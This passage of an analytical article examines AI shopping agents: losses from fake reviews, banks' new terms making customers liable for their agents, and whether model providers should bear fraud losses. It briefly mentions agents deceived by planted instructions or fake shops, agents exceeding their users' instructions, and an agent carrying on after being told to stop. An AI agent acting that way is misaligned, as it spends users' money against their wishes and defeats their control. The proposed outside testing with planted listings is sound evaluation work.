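
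One study followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. Ratings, numbers of reviews and sales all rose, but the rise in ratings was brief. After sellers stopped recruiting, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. This suggests that many buyers had been misled into choosing poor products. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time the seller had already profited.

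The total harm is hard to measure. A 2023 study for the British government estimated that fake reviews cost UK consumers between £50 million and £312 million a year, or roughly £2 to £11 per household. Few people would notice a loss of that size, and hardly anyone could trace it to a particular review. Britain and the United States have since banned fake reviews, but fines do not compensate shoppers.

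Losses of this kind could easily exceed card fraud without appearing in any fraud statistics. Card fraud costs an average of 6.4 cents per $100 spent, or about ten cents on a $150 dehumidifier. The $15 overpayments in the earlier example averaged $1.50 per purchase, fifteen times as much. Shopping agents would increase these losses if they relied on fake reviews, and ratings strongly influenced the agents in ACES.

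### Who pays when an agent is deceived

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB said that AI shopping technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections (Reuters, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). They also said that customers were keen to use agents but did not know whether they would be protected, or whom to approach if something went wrong.

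The banks warned that agents might ask for card details and type them into websites, or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. The second risk matters for liability because a user whose agent pays a fake shop by card can usually request a chargeback, while one whose agent uses a less protected method may have no remedy.

The six banks want to discuss several proposals with policymakers. Companies would have to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, explain more about how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. Shoppers and merchants would be free to choose among compatible services. Disclosure would help issuers judge whether an unusual order came from an agent or a thief, but none of the proposals determines who pays for fraud.

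Within two months, several US banks had decided who pays, at least for agents that log in to a customer's bank account. Wells Fargo changed its terms on 24 November. It may now treat requests made through an outside AI tool as coming directly from the customer, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Colliander adds that the customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds its instructions. To end that responsibility, the customer has to withdraw the agent's permission, keep proof and tell the bank.

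Other banks have taken similar positions. JPMorgan Chase's terms bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details, and customers who let an agent in anyway accept all the risks and losses. Citi's customers bear the loss even if an AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked, although Colliander notes that this term does not cover Citi's own agents. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, as Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

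Banks have security reasons for doing this. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have found agents they never vetted inside customers' accounts, often because customers shared their passwords in breach of the bank's terms. Banks also have money at stake. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest, and several banks are building their own agents.

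The terms apply only as far as the law allows. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, protects customers from unauthorised transfers. But if a customer gives someone access to an account, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. A customer who lends a debit card to a relative, for example, is liable if the relative spends too much. Colliander writes that no regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as a person who has been given access.

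The analogy with a relative is partly right, because the user chose the agent and gave it access. But a relative who misuses a card usually knows they are doing so, whereas a deceived agent may be following a stranger's instructions. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, also asks what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carried on.

The banks' new terms concern access to accounts, so ordinary card rules probably still govern most purchases at shops. The table applies both to several cases in the United States.

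| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card number online | The merchant or the card issuer |
| An agent pays a fake shop by card and nothing arrives | The fake shop's bank, after a chargeback |
| A real shop's machine is louder than its page states | The shop, if the user notices and disputes the payment |
| Accurate but slanted wording leads to a worse purchase | The user |
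| An agent with the user's bank login sends money to a criminal | The user, under the banks' new terms |

The model provider isn't in the right-hand column, although it decides how well the agent resists planted instructions. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it left payments, delivery and returns to the merchant, so disputes over an order would normally go to the merchant too. OpenAI's general terms of use from December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous year. This limits what a user could win in a claim but does not promise a refund.

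Bill Demchak, the chief executive of the US bank PNC, thinks AI developers should bear responsibility for these losses, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). This would follow the logic of the chip card rules, under which the side that had failed to upgrade its defences paid. The provider can see the product page that misled the agent, which a bank never does, and can retrain the model, which a user can't. It also keeps records that could help show what went wrong.

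Providers could probably afford to refund theft. Suppose a provider earns a 3% fee on each $200 order, or $6. Its fees would cover refunds as long as fewer than 3% of orders ended in theft. If 0.5% did, refunds would cost an average of $1 per order.

There are also reasons to limit a provider's liability. Some users would blame the agent for purchases they simply regretted. A provider that had to refund every bad order might allow its agent to buy only from large, familiar shops, which would harm new shops. And if a shopper runs an agent on a downloaded open-weight model, there may be no company to hold liable.

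Regulators have not settled who pays. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (December 2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for agents, including whether they were unfair. In Britain, The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which draws on a survey of 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers, calls liability an unresolved question. It suggests that an answer may come from the Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority set up to study AI in consumer finance.

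### What a provider gains by defending its users

Even without liability, a provider has a reason to protect users if they can leave for a safer rival. There are also many new customers to win. KPMG's *Bringing customers with you* reports that in a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review, 55% saw at least one benefit in using AI for financial services, but only 20% would use AI that acted autonomously. Bob Hedges, the former Visa data chief, told LaMontagne that building lasting trust is the right long-term strategy because lost trust is hard to repair.

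Competition on trust works only if users notice what they have lost. Suppose a provider is considering a check against theft and another against slanted wording, each costing $0.10 per purchase. The provider loses $60 in future profit when a user leaves. Every victim of theft notices and leaves, but only one in twenty people misled by slanted wording does.

| | Check against theft | Check against slanted wording |
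|---|---|---|
| Purchases in which the check prevents a loss | 0.1% | 2% |
| User's loss in each of those purchases | $600 | $15 |
| Users' average gain per purchase | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| Provider's average gain without refunds | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Provider's average gain if it must refund losses that users report | $0.66 | $0.075 |

Both checks are worth more to users than they cost. Without refunds, though, the provider would run neither, because each costs $0.10 and saves the provider only $0.06 (for the first check, 0.1% of $60). A duty to refund makes the theft check clearly worthwhile for the provider. It gives the provider much less reason to run the check against slanted wording, because most users who overpay never ask for a refund.

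Sales commissions slightly weaken the provider's case for the second check. A 3% commission on an extra $15 is 45 cents, so preventing overpayment in 2% of purchases costs the provider an average of about one cent per purchase. Advertising could weaken the case more. If sellers paid the provider a $3 placement fee for each overpaid order, preventing those orders would cost it an average of 6 cents per purchase, which would cancel the whole gain from keeping users' trust.

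Social media advertising shows how a company can tolerate fraud that other people pay for. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to the documents he saw, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty, and charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. A Meta spokesman called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive.

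Meta also runs Muse, but an agent business may turn out differently. A user who loses money through an agent knows which company to blame, while someone who falls for a fraudulent advertisement may blame only the scammer. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions also has less to gain from a bad purchase than one that relies on advertising or commissions. But users of either kind of provider would struggle to tell whether their agent had paid $15 too much.

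Outside testing could make those small losses visible. A tester could measure the products in a market, plant some misleading listings, give every agent the same shopping tasks there, and publish how much each agent overpaid. According to LaMontagne, Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, is among the groups exploring agents that consumers own. If shoppers chose agents partly by such scores, a provider could lose customers over slanted wording even if the people misled by it never noticed.
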